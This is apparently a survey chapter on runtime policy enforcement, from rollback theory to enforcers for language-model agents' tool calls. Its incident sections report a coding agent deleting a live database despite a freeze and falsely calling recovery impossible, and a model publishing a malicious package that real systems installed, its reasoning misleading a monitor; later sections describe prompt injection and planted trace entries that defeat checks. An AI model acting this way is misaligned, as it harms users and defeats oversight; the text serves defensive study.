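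Researchers in fault tolerance study the same difficulty, because they want to return a crashed system to an earlier state. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, distinguish events by how hard they are to undo:

- A change to a program's own memory is easy to undo.
- A message to another program is hard to undo, because the recipient may have to return to an earlier state too.
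- Output that a user has already seen is impossible to undo.

Undoing one message can also require undoing others. If the recipient has since sent messages of its own, the programs that received them have to return to an earlier state too. In the worst case, which engineers call the domino effect, every program in the system restarts from the beginning.

Audits can reduce violations without undoing any of their effects, because a person who expects an audit may decide against a violation. To deter someone who weighs gain against risk, the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain. If an audit finds 10 percent of violations, a penalty of 500 dollars deters only violations that bring in less than 50 dollars. Audits do little against mistakes, because a person who doesn't notice a violation doesn't weigh its risks. The same is true of a faulty program, although the threat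 of an audit may persuade its owner to test it better.

Insurance spreads the cost of damage but doesn't undo it. This is enough when money can replace what is lost, such as a broken machine, but a payment can't make a published medical record private again. An insurer also needs a rough estimate of how often losses occur and how large they get, which is hard to make for new kinds of systems.

These measures show that the argument applies to fewer actions than it first seems to, because compensation or insurance is enough for many violations. They don't refute it for effects that nobody can remove, offset or pay for.

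### The output-commit problem

A system that recovers from crashes has to deal with irreversible actions even if it never breaks a rule. It regularly saves its state and returns to the last saved state after a crash, but this doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. Before the system sends such output, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state it sends the output from, whatever fails later. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the output-commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*.

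Lowell and colleagues give the example of a program that flips a coin and prints the result. Suppose it prints "heads" and crashes before saving anything. After the restart it flips again and prints "tails". Either result is correct on its own, but no correct run prints both. The program can avoid this by saving the result of the flip before it prints.

In general, a system recovers consistently from such crashes if and only if each process saves its unpredictable events before any visible output that depends on them, and before any other process saves a state that depends on them. Unpredictable events include user input, incoming messages and readings of the clock. This requirement slows the system, because output has to wait until the events it depends on are saved. Lowell and colleagues measured an overhead of 0 to 12 percent in several real applications.

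Output commit, like enforcement, requires a step to finish before an effect leaves the system. That step saves state, which guarantees that the output is consistent with the rest of the run but not that it is correct. Lowell and colleagues assume that a faulty program stops before it produces wrong output. Saving can also do harm, because the saved state may already contain the error, and the program then fails again after every restart. In their tests, this conflict between saving state and discarding the error made recovery impossible for more than 90 percent of application faults. Saving a checkpoint before each irreversible action therefore doesn't replace checking whether the action is allowed.

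### When the decision depends on a reply

Irreversibility limits enforcers too. An enforcer can't withdraw an action it has released, but it may need to release the action to find out whether it was acceptable. In Ligatti's example, a program sends an email and waits for the reply. The enforcer can't pretend to send the email and decide once the reply arrives, because the recipient can't reply until the email is actually sent.

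Suppose a policy allows a message only if the recipient answers "yes". When the program attempts the `send`, the enforcer has three options:

- It can send the message, but the recipient may answer "no", and the message is already out.
- It can refuse, but the recipient might have answered "yes".
- It can hold the message back and tell the program that it has gone out. The program then waits forever.

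An enforcer that inserts actions may also be unable to undo them. For example, the data-protection enforcer of Hublet and colleagues erases a person's data when the deadline for an erasure request arrives. If the request was a clerical error and there is no backup, the data cannot be recovered.

Edit automata avoid the email problem only because their model always lets them wait for the next action before deciding about the current one. The model leaves out the results a program might need from one action before it can attempt the next. Ligatti and Reddy point out that it therefore can't describe a program that reads an input and prints it, `x = input(); output(x)`, because the program can't attempt the `output` until it has received a value for `x`. They call postponing decisions without limit "normally unrealistic".

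### Automata that must return a result

Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, made the opposite assumption. In their model, a program always waits for the result of each action before attempting the next. They call the enforcers in this model mandatory-results automata. Each enforcer sits between the program and the system that executes its actions, and handles both the program's actions and the system's results.

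Let $A$ be the set of actions, $R$ the set of results and $E = A \cup R$ the set of all events. With $Q$ as its set of states, the enforcer has a transition function

$$\delta : Q \times E \to Q \times E .$$

Each time an event arrives, the enforcer changes its state and outputs one event. If it outputs an action, the system executes the action and returns a result. If it outputs a result, the program receives it and can continue. The enforcer may have the system execute several actions before it returns a result to the program, but the program can attempt its next action only after receiving that result.

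The table shows two of Ligatti and Reddy's examples. One enforcer hides certain files from a program that lists a directory with `ls`. The other prompts the user to confirm before a program shuts down the computer.

| Event | Hiding files | Confirming a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The program attempts | `ls` | `shutdown` |
| The enforcer executes | `ls` | a window that asks for confirmation |
| The system returns | `foo.txt`, `.hidden` | `OK` |
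| The enforcer puts out | `foo.txt`, to the program | `shutdown`, to the system |

If the user cancels the shutdown, the enforcer returns an empty result to the program and the computer keeps running. The enforcer can prevent the shutdown, which would interrupt everyone's work, because the user gives it the information it needs beforehand. With the email, that information comes only from the effect itself.

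Earlier models could not describe the file example because they had no results for an enforcer to change. But hiding files works only because the enforcer sits between the system and the program. The system has already produced the full list, and the enforcer prevents the program from receiving it.

| Enforcer | Changes actions | Changes results | Has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting enforcer | no, it can only end the run | no | at each action |
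| Mandatory-results automaton | yes | yes | before the program's next action |
| Edit automaton | yes | no | after any number of later actions |

A mandatory-results automaton can still postpone an action if the program accepts a made-up result, as in Ligatti's cash-machine policy. It cannot postpone an action such as `input` this way, because it cannot make up the result.

### Which properties remain enforceable

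In this model, a policy can refer to both what the program attempts and what takes effect. It can therefore specify exactly how the enforcer must respond, and transparency becomes part of the policy instead of a separate condition.

According to Ligatti, some mandatory-results automaton soundly enforces a policy $P$ if and only if there is a recursively enumerable set of finite traces, here called $T$, with these features:

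- $T$ contains the empty trace, which also has to satisfy $P$ because a program may do nothing.
- For every trace in $T$ and every event that can arrive next, either $P$ accepts a run that ends with this arrival, or the enforcer has a response that satisfies $P$ and leads to another trace in $T$.
- Every infinite trace that violates $P$ leaves $T$ after finitely many events.

The set $T$ has the same role as the safe states in the games used to build shields, because the enforcer can always stay in it.

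Some of these policies are not safety properties. Under the file-hiding policy, a run may not end right after the program attempts `ls`, because the enforcer must still respond. Once the enforcer passes the `ls` on, the invalid trace becomes valid, which is impossible under a safety property. The enforcer can still guarantee this policy because the missing event is its own action, which it can take at once. It can't supply the missing `answer` under policy B (every `request` eventually gets an `answer`), because that event comes from the system.

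*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) concluded that enforcers that return results can enforce all safety policies and some others, including some nontrivial liveness policies. One example is the policy that the enforcer responds to everything it receives, which is a liveness property because a response can always come later.

The comparison with safety properties depends on whether policies can cover attempted actions. If they can, "the program never attempts a `shutdown`" is a safety property that no enforcer can guarantee, because an enforcer can refuse to execute the `shutdown` only after the program has attempted it.

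Exact enforcement is even stricter because the enforcer must also be able to produce every trace the policy allows. This means that after each arrival, the policy must either require the enforcer to stop or allow exactly one response. The policy "Return some subset of the files" can't be exactly enforced because it allows more than one response.

The assumption that programs always wait is conservative. Many programs write a log entry and continue without reading the result, and an enforcer could safely hold back such an entry. Ligatti and Reddy suggest a model between theirs and edit automata, but the enforcer would then need information about when the program is waiting and for which action. Code analysis might provide this, though they expect it could get complicated.

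### Late alarms and wrongly blocked actions

The damage from late detection grows with the speed of the system. If an agent takes 20 actions a minute and someone stops it 90 seconds after a violation, 30 further actions will have taken effect. To limit this to one action, the alarm and the response together must take no more than 3 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to read the alarm and find the right switch, 200 further actions will take effect.

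A preventive check avoids this delay but sometimes blocks acceptable actions. If it blocks 1 percent of them, it interrupts the same agent about 12 times an hour, or once every five minutes. Users who are interrupted that often will probably look for a way to turn the check off.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation does. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 would be a violation, and the check catches every violation. It then blocks about 10 good actions for each violation it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a violation does more harm than 10 wrong blocks. If it catches half the violations, the figure rises to 20. The harm from a reversible violation is the cleanup plus whatever goes wrong in the meantime, which may well be less than the harm from the wrong blocks, while irreversible violations more often do greater harm than the blocks.

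This favours a mixed design, in which the mechanism checks irreversible actions beforehand and only monitors the rest. If 1 in 50 of the agent's actions is irreversible, the check examines 24 actions an hour and wrongly blocks one about every four hours. The design depends on sorting the actions correctly, because an irreversible action misclassified as reversible runs without a prior check. The opposite mistake only causes some unnecessary interruptions.

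### Access first, review later

Some researchers have argued for enforcing even access control, the classic preventive mechanism, after the fact. In *Optimistic Security* (1999), Povey observes that nobody can write down every legitimate need in advance, so a system that refuses everything its rules don't foresee will sometimes refuse people who have good reasons. Povey's system lets users exceed their normal rights, records what they do, and relies on administrators to find abuses, undo them and punish those responsible.

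In *A Posteriori Compliance Control* (2007), Etalle and Winsborough apply a related idea to documents that move between organisations, where no single enforcer controls every copy. Users may act on a document freely, but an auditor can later ask them to show that the policy allowed what they did.

Hospitals use a narrower version, often called "breaking the glass" after the cover on a fire alarm. A doctor who lacks the right to open a patient's record can override the refusal in an emergency, and someone reviews the override later.

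Povey's approach fits the argument about irreversible actions because it requires that the system can return to an acceptable state. The emergency override fits less well, since a doctor who has read a record can't be made to forget it. Most people would still want the override, because an unconscious patient may die if the doctor can't find out about an allergy. Refusing an action can therefore have irreversible effects too. The argument establishes when a check has to happen, but not that uncertain cases should be refused. The override is itself a preventive check, and it grants access when a doctor states that there is an emergency, even if that is uncertain.

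Reviewing an action afterwards also requires someone to hold responsible. A doctor can be identified and can lose their licence, but when software acts on its own, only the people who run it can answer to an auditor.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent deleted it despite a "code and action freeze" on the project and Lemkin's instruction not to proceed without human approval.

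The deletion turned out to be reversible. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database, and he wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that it had called this impossible. The rollback worked anyway. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes, and Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. Restoring the data undid the main effect of the deletion, though Lemkin still lost the time he spent on the recovery.

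The agent's mistake matters for any design that treats reversible and irreversible actions differently, because an agent's own statement is weak evidence of whether an action can be undone. Here the agent's statement made a recoverable loss look permanent, which could have led Lemkin to give up on the data. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly classified a deletion as reversible could destroy data that had no backup.

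Replit responded with both kinds of measures. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode for the agent and better rollback for damage that still occurs. According to SFist (2025), the company also began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically". An agent that works on a development copy can't reach the live data, so separation prevents the deletion without having to judge individual commands.

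### A package on a public repository

Some effects of the other incident were permanent. In the September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic describes how its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a security test. The task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

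The model read in a document that one of the company's simulated users regularly installed a certain Python package. PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, had no package of that name. The model published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

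| Effect | What a later action could do |
|---|---|
| The package was available to everyone | PyPI removed it within about an hour |
| The package's code ran on 15 systems | nothing can undo the runs, though owners can clean the systems |
| The model obtained a company's credentials | the company can replace them |
| The model entered the company's database | nothing can undo the access |

PyPI's automatic removal was fast for a response after the fact and prevented further installations, but it came too late for the 15 systems. Other detection was much slower. The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

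An early warning could have helped in this case. The model settled on its plan at around action 65 of 1,881 and published the package only after action 1,390. In between, it tried to register email accounts and looked for phone numbers and money. The runs in these incidents took 10 to 34 hours. At an even pace, the more than 1,300 actions between the plan and publication would have taken at least about seven hours, so an alarm delayed by an hour would still have come in time.

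But a person or a monitor has to recognise the warning signs. Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the record of the incident. One that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. When given the transcripts without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

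A classifier that checks each action before it runs would have denied 66 percent of the actions. In a limited number of replays, the model often tried a similar action after a refusal and was refused again. The same classifier would have denied only 7 percent of the actions in another of the incidents, which looked more like an ordinary security exercise.

Anthropic also has classifiers that block cyberattacks, and a single flag is enough to end a session. They flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each of the three main incidents, including many before the models reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests because they flag so much there. A test of attacking skills consists largely of actions the classifiers are meant to stop, so nearly every block would be a mistake. The tests relied on isolation from the internet instead, and Anthropic believes working isolation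 would have prevented the incidents.

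## Enforcing policies on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it treats some of that text as tool calls, such as "refund order 17 to this card". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the model generates a call, the software reads it, a tool executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. An enforcer outside the model can intervene after the software reads the call and before the tool executes it, when the call has not yet had any effect. The enforcer can allow the call, refuse it, replace it, or defer it until a person approves.

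The enforcer doesn't need to know why the model chose a call. It receives the same proposed action whether the model misunderstood the task or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a document (prompt injection).

### What the enforcer controls

Tool calls and their arguments are controllable, while most other events in an agent's run are only observable.

| Event | What the enforcer can do |
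|---|---|
| The agent proposes a call | refuse, replace or defer it |
| The call has arguments, such as an amount or a recipient | change them before the tool runs |
| A tool returns a result | withhold the result from the agent, but not undo what the tool did |
| The user writes a message | observe it |
| Time passes | observe it |
| Another agent or a person changes shared data | observe it, if the change is visible at all |

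*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system in which each policy is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For example, a contract may include the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the service supplies bad data, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the environment, not the agent.

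### An identity check before a refund

Kamath and colleagues test their system, Agent-C, on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline in which a second model plays the customer. The shop's agent must confirm the customer's identity before any other step. Agent-C's policy language expresses such rules with predicates like `Before` and `After`, which relate two calls and their data. Kamath and colleagues print the identity rule for the tool that looks up an order. The corresponding rule for a refund is:

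$$\text{refund of order } o \text{ at step } t \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t : \text{ an identity check at } t' \text{ returned the owner of } o .$$

A second rule requires the refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Suppose Anna placed order 17 and paid by card, and Ben placed order 18. Anna is talking to the agent.

| Proposed call | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
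| Refund order 17 to the card | no identity check so far | refused |
| Find the customer by email | no rule applies | runs and returns "Anna" |
| Refund order 18 to the card | the identity check returned Anna, but Ben owns the order | refused |
| Refund order 17 to a PayPal account | identity is fine, but Anna paid by card | refused |
| Refund order 17 to the card | both rules hold | runs |

For each proposed call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

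1. It extracts the tool's name and the arguments from the model's output.
2. It looks up the facts that the policy needs, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the policy into a logical formula.
4. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, determines whether some continuation of the trace satisfies the policy.
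5. If one exists, the tool runs. Otherwise the model generates another call.

In the first row of the table, the refund would be the first event. An identity check could no longer come before it, so no continuation of the trace could satisfy the policy. Basin and colleagues' enforcer applies the same test, accepting a trace if and only if it is a prefix of an acceptable one.

If the model's token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C returns to the start of the rejected call and makes the same violation less likely on the next attempt. For models behind a commercial interface, it has to resubmit the whole prompt. With the small model Qwen3-8B, returning to the start of the call used up to 40 percent fewer input tokens and 54 percent fewer output tokens than resubmitting the prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message with the possible reasons for the failure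 to the model's next input.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant. A call runs only if the solver finds a valid continuation, so Agent-C refuses any call for which the solver reaches its two-minute time limit. Refusing these calls keeps the enforcer sound but can make it less transparent, since some of them may be compliant.

### Other ways to decide about a call

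AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, uses rules that each have a trigger, conditions on the current context and a response such as refusing the call. It evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the triggering action. Such a rule can easily test whether an identity check has occurred. Testing whether the check returned the owner of this order is harder, because the rule has to link data from two calls.

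*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written instructions that come with agent "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. Its policy language has six temporal forms, including "never", "only after" and "must later be followed by", and variables that tie two calls to the same value. In one recorded run, an agent processed video from a moving car. The policy required the agent to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it in the next step. The agent validated only the final output, so each call looked correct but the run violated the policy. VIGIL uses an SMT solver to identify both the violation and the call responsible. After VIGIL blocks the call, the surrounding software can stop the run, ask the user or restore an earlier state.

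ContrAgent's contracts are formulas in linear temporal logic for finite traces. Each formula can be translated into a finite automaton, but ContrAgent instead stores the part of the formula that the run still has to satisfy and rewrites it after each event, so the computation per check doesn't grow with the length of the trace. By default, ContrAgent blocks a violating call, but a contract can instead redirect the call to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person.

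This rewriting can detect a violation late, because ContrAgent reports a permanent violation only when the formula simplifies to "false". Suppose a badly written contract requires a refund at some point after an escalation but also forbids every refund after it. Once the escalation happens, a violation is unavoidable, but rewriting alone may not simplify "a refund eventually, and never a refund" to "false".

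FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which events may have influenced which others. Its policies are rules in Datalog, a logical query language for databases. For example, one policy denies an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file:

$$\mathrm{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \mathrm{ExternalSend}(a),\ \mathrm{Tainted}(a),\ \mathrm{HasSecret}(a).$$

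Other rules pass the labels "tainted" and "has a secret" from each event to the events that depend on it. Datalog evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts. If the rules derive both a permission and a denial, the denial takes precedence.

The dependency graph is most useful when there are several agents or separate conversations. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on every message in its input, because it can't determine which ones the model used. A single agent that has read a secret file therefore keeps the "secret" label while the file's contents stay in its input. For such an agent, the rule is close to policy A (no `send` after a `read`) with an added condition about untrusted text.

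ProbGuard, which Xiao and colleagues discuss among related systems, uses a learned model of the agent to estimate the risk of future violations and intervenes when the estimate reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 20 percent, it would stop a call that is harmless in itself if the model estimated a 30 percent chance of a later violation. Like the probabilistic shields for learning agents, it intervenes earlier but gives up certainty, and its protection depends on how accurate the learned model is.

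| System | Decides by | On a violation | Theoretical class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | evaluating triggered rules | gives the response set in the rule | suppresses single actions |
| Agent-C | searching for a valid continuation | makes the model generate another call | suppresses single actions |
| FORGE | deriving a permission or denial from earlier events | blocks the call and explains why | suppresses single actions |
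| VIGIL | checking the trace with the new call | blocks the call and identifies the fault | suppresses actions, or halts |
| ContrAgent | updating a formula after each event | blocks, redirects or escalates | suppresses or replaces actions |
| ProbGuard | estimating future risk | intervenes at a threshold | looks ahead |

None of these systems uses the full power of an edit automaton, which can hold calls back while the agent continues. An agent usually needs the result of one call to choose the next, as in Ligatti and Reddy's model of programs that wait for results, so deferring a call to a person pauses the agent. As Ray proved for gates on tool calls, an enforcer that only refuses or replaces single actions can guarantee only safety properties.

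### Violations, task success and running time

In the customer-service tests, refusing calls mostly didn't make agents fail more often. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without the system to the result with it.

| System | Test and model | Violations or successful attacks | Task success | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | τ-bench shop, Qwen3-32B | 62.3% → 15.9% | 25.5% → 37.4% | 23% |
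| Agent-C | τ-bench shop, Qwen3-32B | 62.3% → 0% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 44% |
| Agent-C | τ-bench shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | – |
| FORGE | τ²-bench airline, three models | – | 74.7% → 81.5% | under 7% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 30% |
| ContrAgent | SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% → 2% | 91% → 90% | 7% |

τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench, AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in tool results, and SOPBench tests whether agents follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains. The violations in the last row are forbidden tasks that the agent carried out. The running times in the first two rows are averages over the shop and the airline.

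Agent-C had zero policy violations, as its proof predicts, so its gain in task success is the more informative result. But part of that gain follows from the definition of success, since Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy. Agent-C also did worse than AgentSpec on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, with 35.8 percent success compared to 38.7 percent.

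FORGE's results are clearer evidence that blocking a tool call can help an agent complete its task. On the τ²-bench airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call, the success rate rose by an average of 31 percentage points. Success on τ²-bench depends on the final state of a database, so a forbidden cancellation can make a task fail if it goes through. FORGE also returns the reason for blocking a call, so the agent can correct its plan.

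On AgentDojo the effect is the opposite, because an agent often has legitimate reasons to use data from a document it can't trust, and rules that stop attacks also block some of this work. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a stricter policy, which forbids consequential calls whenever untrusted text is in the agent's context. Under this policy, 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded, but so did only 33.2 percent of harmless tasks. Both policies ran alongside a simpler defence that repeats the user's request, which had already reduced the attack success rate to 14.1 percent without FORGE.

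Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on recorded runs, so the test did not measure task success. VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violating runs and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones, while AgentSpec detected 34 and wrongly flagged 12. The published comparisons with AgentSpec come from the developers of competing systems, who also wrote the AgentSpec rules for their tests. A check with VIGIL took 4.4 seconds on average, but a language model spent more than 90 percent of that time translating the instructions into policies. A deployment could translate them once and store the policies, which took about 0.3 seconds to check.

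VIGIL also raised 44 alerts on 216 runs with published skills, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one run, the instructions required the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date. The version check failed, and the agent ran its deployment commands anyway.

### Effects that bypass the checked calls

These results depend on complete mediation, the condition that every relevant action passes through the enforcer. FORGE attaches its checks to common web-request libraries and to the functions an agent framework uses to run tools. Code can bypass both by opening a network connection directly, and Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee for such code.

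When a tool runs code, the trace of tool calls doesn't include the steps the code performs. In one of the violations VIGIL missed, the policy required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. The agent called a script named `secure_archive.py`, which created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, but the trace contained only the call to the script. An enforcer on tool calls can either refuse all such scripts or allow them all. Checking what a script does requires a lower-level mechanism, such as a sandbox that checks file operations or network connections.

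Attacks can also work through the agent's final answer. In FORGE's AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the text of the answer, which the enforcer didn't check. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others targeted the text of its reply.

The enforcer also has to observe everything its decision depends on. If a tool starts several tasks at once, FORGE may decide before it has recorded the messages they send. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If a colleague transfers order 17 to Ben between the ownership check and the refund, Agent-C allows a refund it should refuse.

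### Whether the predicates match what people mean

An agent can often achieve the same effect in several ways. It can delete a file with a dedicated tool, a shell command or a few lines of Python, so a rule that names only the dedicated tool misses the other two. A policy can instead list what the agent may do, but such a list is rarely complete. In Li and colleagues' test, Progent, which uses lists of permitted calls, wrongly flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs.

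VIGIL translates different forms of the same operation into one kind of event, such as "read a file", with the file's name as an argument. To do this, it uses a catalogue of common commands and also analyses scripts supplied with a task. Without this treatment of arguments, it detected 64 percent of violations instead of 96 percent.

Another approach is to check the effect of a call instead of its name. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) first run each call on a copy of a simulated world and carry it out only if the policy permits the result. In a medical evacuation example, the policy forbids opening a data channel with any tool if a patient's record could then reach an unauthorised organisation. In the simulations, agents reached a forbidden state in most missions without this check and in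 none with it. After about four in five refusals, the agent still found an acceptable solution. The method requires a copy that predicts effects accurately, which is feasible for file permissions but not for a stranger's reaction to an email.

A rule that checks the right event can still misstate the policy. The shop in τ-bench allows refunds to an *existing* gift card, but the rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". The rule is therefore weaker than the policy unless the refund tool itself checks that the card exists and belongs to the customer. A rule can also be stricter than the policy. A calendar skill restricted *bulk* changes, but the model that translated its instructions for VIGIL omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved one appointment.

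Simple text matching causes similar mistakes. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used the letters "ack" to recognise approvals, which also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. A rule that requires approval is ineffective when the trace contains a false one. Correcting this and a related error raised the share of successful attacks they detected from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

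### Who can write into the trace

Rules about the past work only if the trace is trustworthy and records what they refer to. The study with the "ack" error tested this by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, a monitor for temporal logic with data. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a series of harmless calls leads to a harmful one. Five general rules required earlier approval for risky actions, such as deletions and payments.

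The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 percent of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3 percent of harmless AgentDojo runs. Harmless runs were flagged mainly because the recordings rarely contain approvals, and when a recording has none, a rule such as "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs. At these rates, the rules could help people decide which runs to review, but an enforcer that used them would block most ordinary banking.

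| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

If an alarm is raised at the harmful call, an enforcer can still refuse the call, but someone who reads reports afterwards learns of it too late to stop it. When an AgentDojo alarm came earlier, it came a median of one call before the harmful one.

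More precise rules use the origin of data, such as where the account number in a payment came from. But an attacker can often write into the trace. Suppose a rule allows a payment only if the account number appeared earlier in the trace. An attacker can email the number to the agent, and the payment then satisfies the rule. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line defeated a simple check of this kind on 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

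They remedy this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it, so an account number counts only if it came from a lookup meant to supply account numbers, such as one in the user's address book. This stopped the tested attack without reducing detection or flagging more harmless runs. However, it relies on the source of the lookup being trustworthy, so an attacker who can edit the address book would still succeed.

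The agent can also write into the trace. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool named `action_confirmed`, which records that a customer has agreed to an action. An agent that misunderstands the customer, or follows a planted instruction, could call this tool when the customer has not agreed, and Agent-C would accept the next step. It would be safer if the software that displays the question and receives the click recorded the confirmation.

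In FORGE, the component that evaluates the policy verifies a user's credentials itself, so the agent's software can't invent a user. Approvals can also be tied to a single agent session. Palumbo and colleagues tested such a rule in a system where several agents study drug side effects and need approval before they consult a government database. The agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers with FORGE were still correct.

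### Fixed rules and model-based judges

A second language model can judge each call or the whole run, in place of fixed rules. This judge can apply a policy written in ordinary language and react to situations nobody foresaw. It can also interpret text that a rule can't, such as the free-text description in the medical-evacuation example, which mentions ammunition even though the form's cargo field looks harmless.

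The evidence for fixed rules is strongest where the policy is a detailed procedure. On SOPBench, a model that judged every call stopped 98 percent of the forbidden tasks, as many as ContrAgent. But the agent completed 24 percent of the permitted tasks under the judge and 90 percent under ContrAgent. The judge also added 1.34 seconds per task, compared with 0.135 for ContrAgent. On the recorded runs that Li and colleagues used, a judge wrongly flagged 5 harmless runs, fewer than VIGIL's 8, but it missed 24 of the 72 violations.

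Judges do better when a violation depends on meaning. On AgentDojo runs, the judge was almost as accurate as VIGIL. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records with various safety risks, ContrAgent's combined score for precision and recall was 91.8 percent, against 74.4 percent for GPT-4o, but a judge that could consult examples of earlier cases scored higher still. ContrAgent mainly missed cases where the problem was in the content rather than the sequence of calls.

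The two methods also fail differently. A judge reads the same text as the agent, so an attacker can try to mislead both, and Palumbo and colleagues note that adaptive attackers can get past defences that rely on detection. A judge may also reach different verdicts on the same run. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same trace, and people can inspect and correct it. Until someone corrects a faulty rule, it makes the same mistake every time, and an attacker who finds a gap can exploit it repeatedly.

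In several systems, a language model drafts the rules before the run. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the τ-bench shop policy into rules for Agent-C, and the results with Qwen3-8B were identical to those with handwritten rules. A person can review such a draft, but not thousands of separate verdicts during a run. FORGE also lets a rule use the output of a classifier. The rule applies the classifier's verdict consistently, but the verdict can be wrong.

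### Why blocking can't make an agent finish its task

"The agent eventually finishes the task" is a liveness property, because the agent could still finish no matter how long it has worked. No single call violates the property, so the enforcer has nothing to refuse. The property is easy to check once the session has ended. τ²-bench, for example, compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

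ContrAgent and Agent-C both check for unfinished duties at the end of a run. If a contract requires a confirmation after each refund, ContrAgent keeps the duty open until the agent sends it. If the duty is still open at the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent, and if the confirmation still doesn't come, it records a failure. When the agent tries to stop, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace may end there. If duties are still open, it marks the run as ended in error. The theorem that every finished run obeys the policy covers only runs without this mark.

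A reminder can help, but it guarantees nothing. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent's refusals reduced success from 90 to 83 percent because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, although it could have.

A deadline turns part of the duty to confirm a refund into a safety property. An enforcer can guarantee that at most four other calls come between a refund and its confirmation by refusing everything except the confirmation after the fourth. The agent may then stop making calls, which satisfies the rule but leaves the customer without a confirmation.

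Sometimes the enforcer can perform the missing action itself. For example, it can send a standard refund confirmation, because the refund call already contains the order number and amount. It can't finish a task whose remaining steps require the agent's judgement, such as finding a flight that suits the customer, unless it can plan those steps itself.
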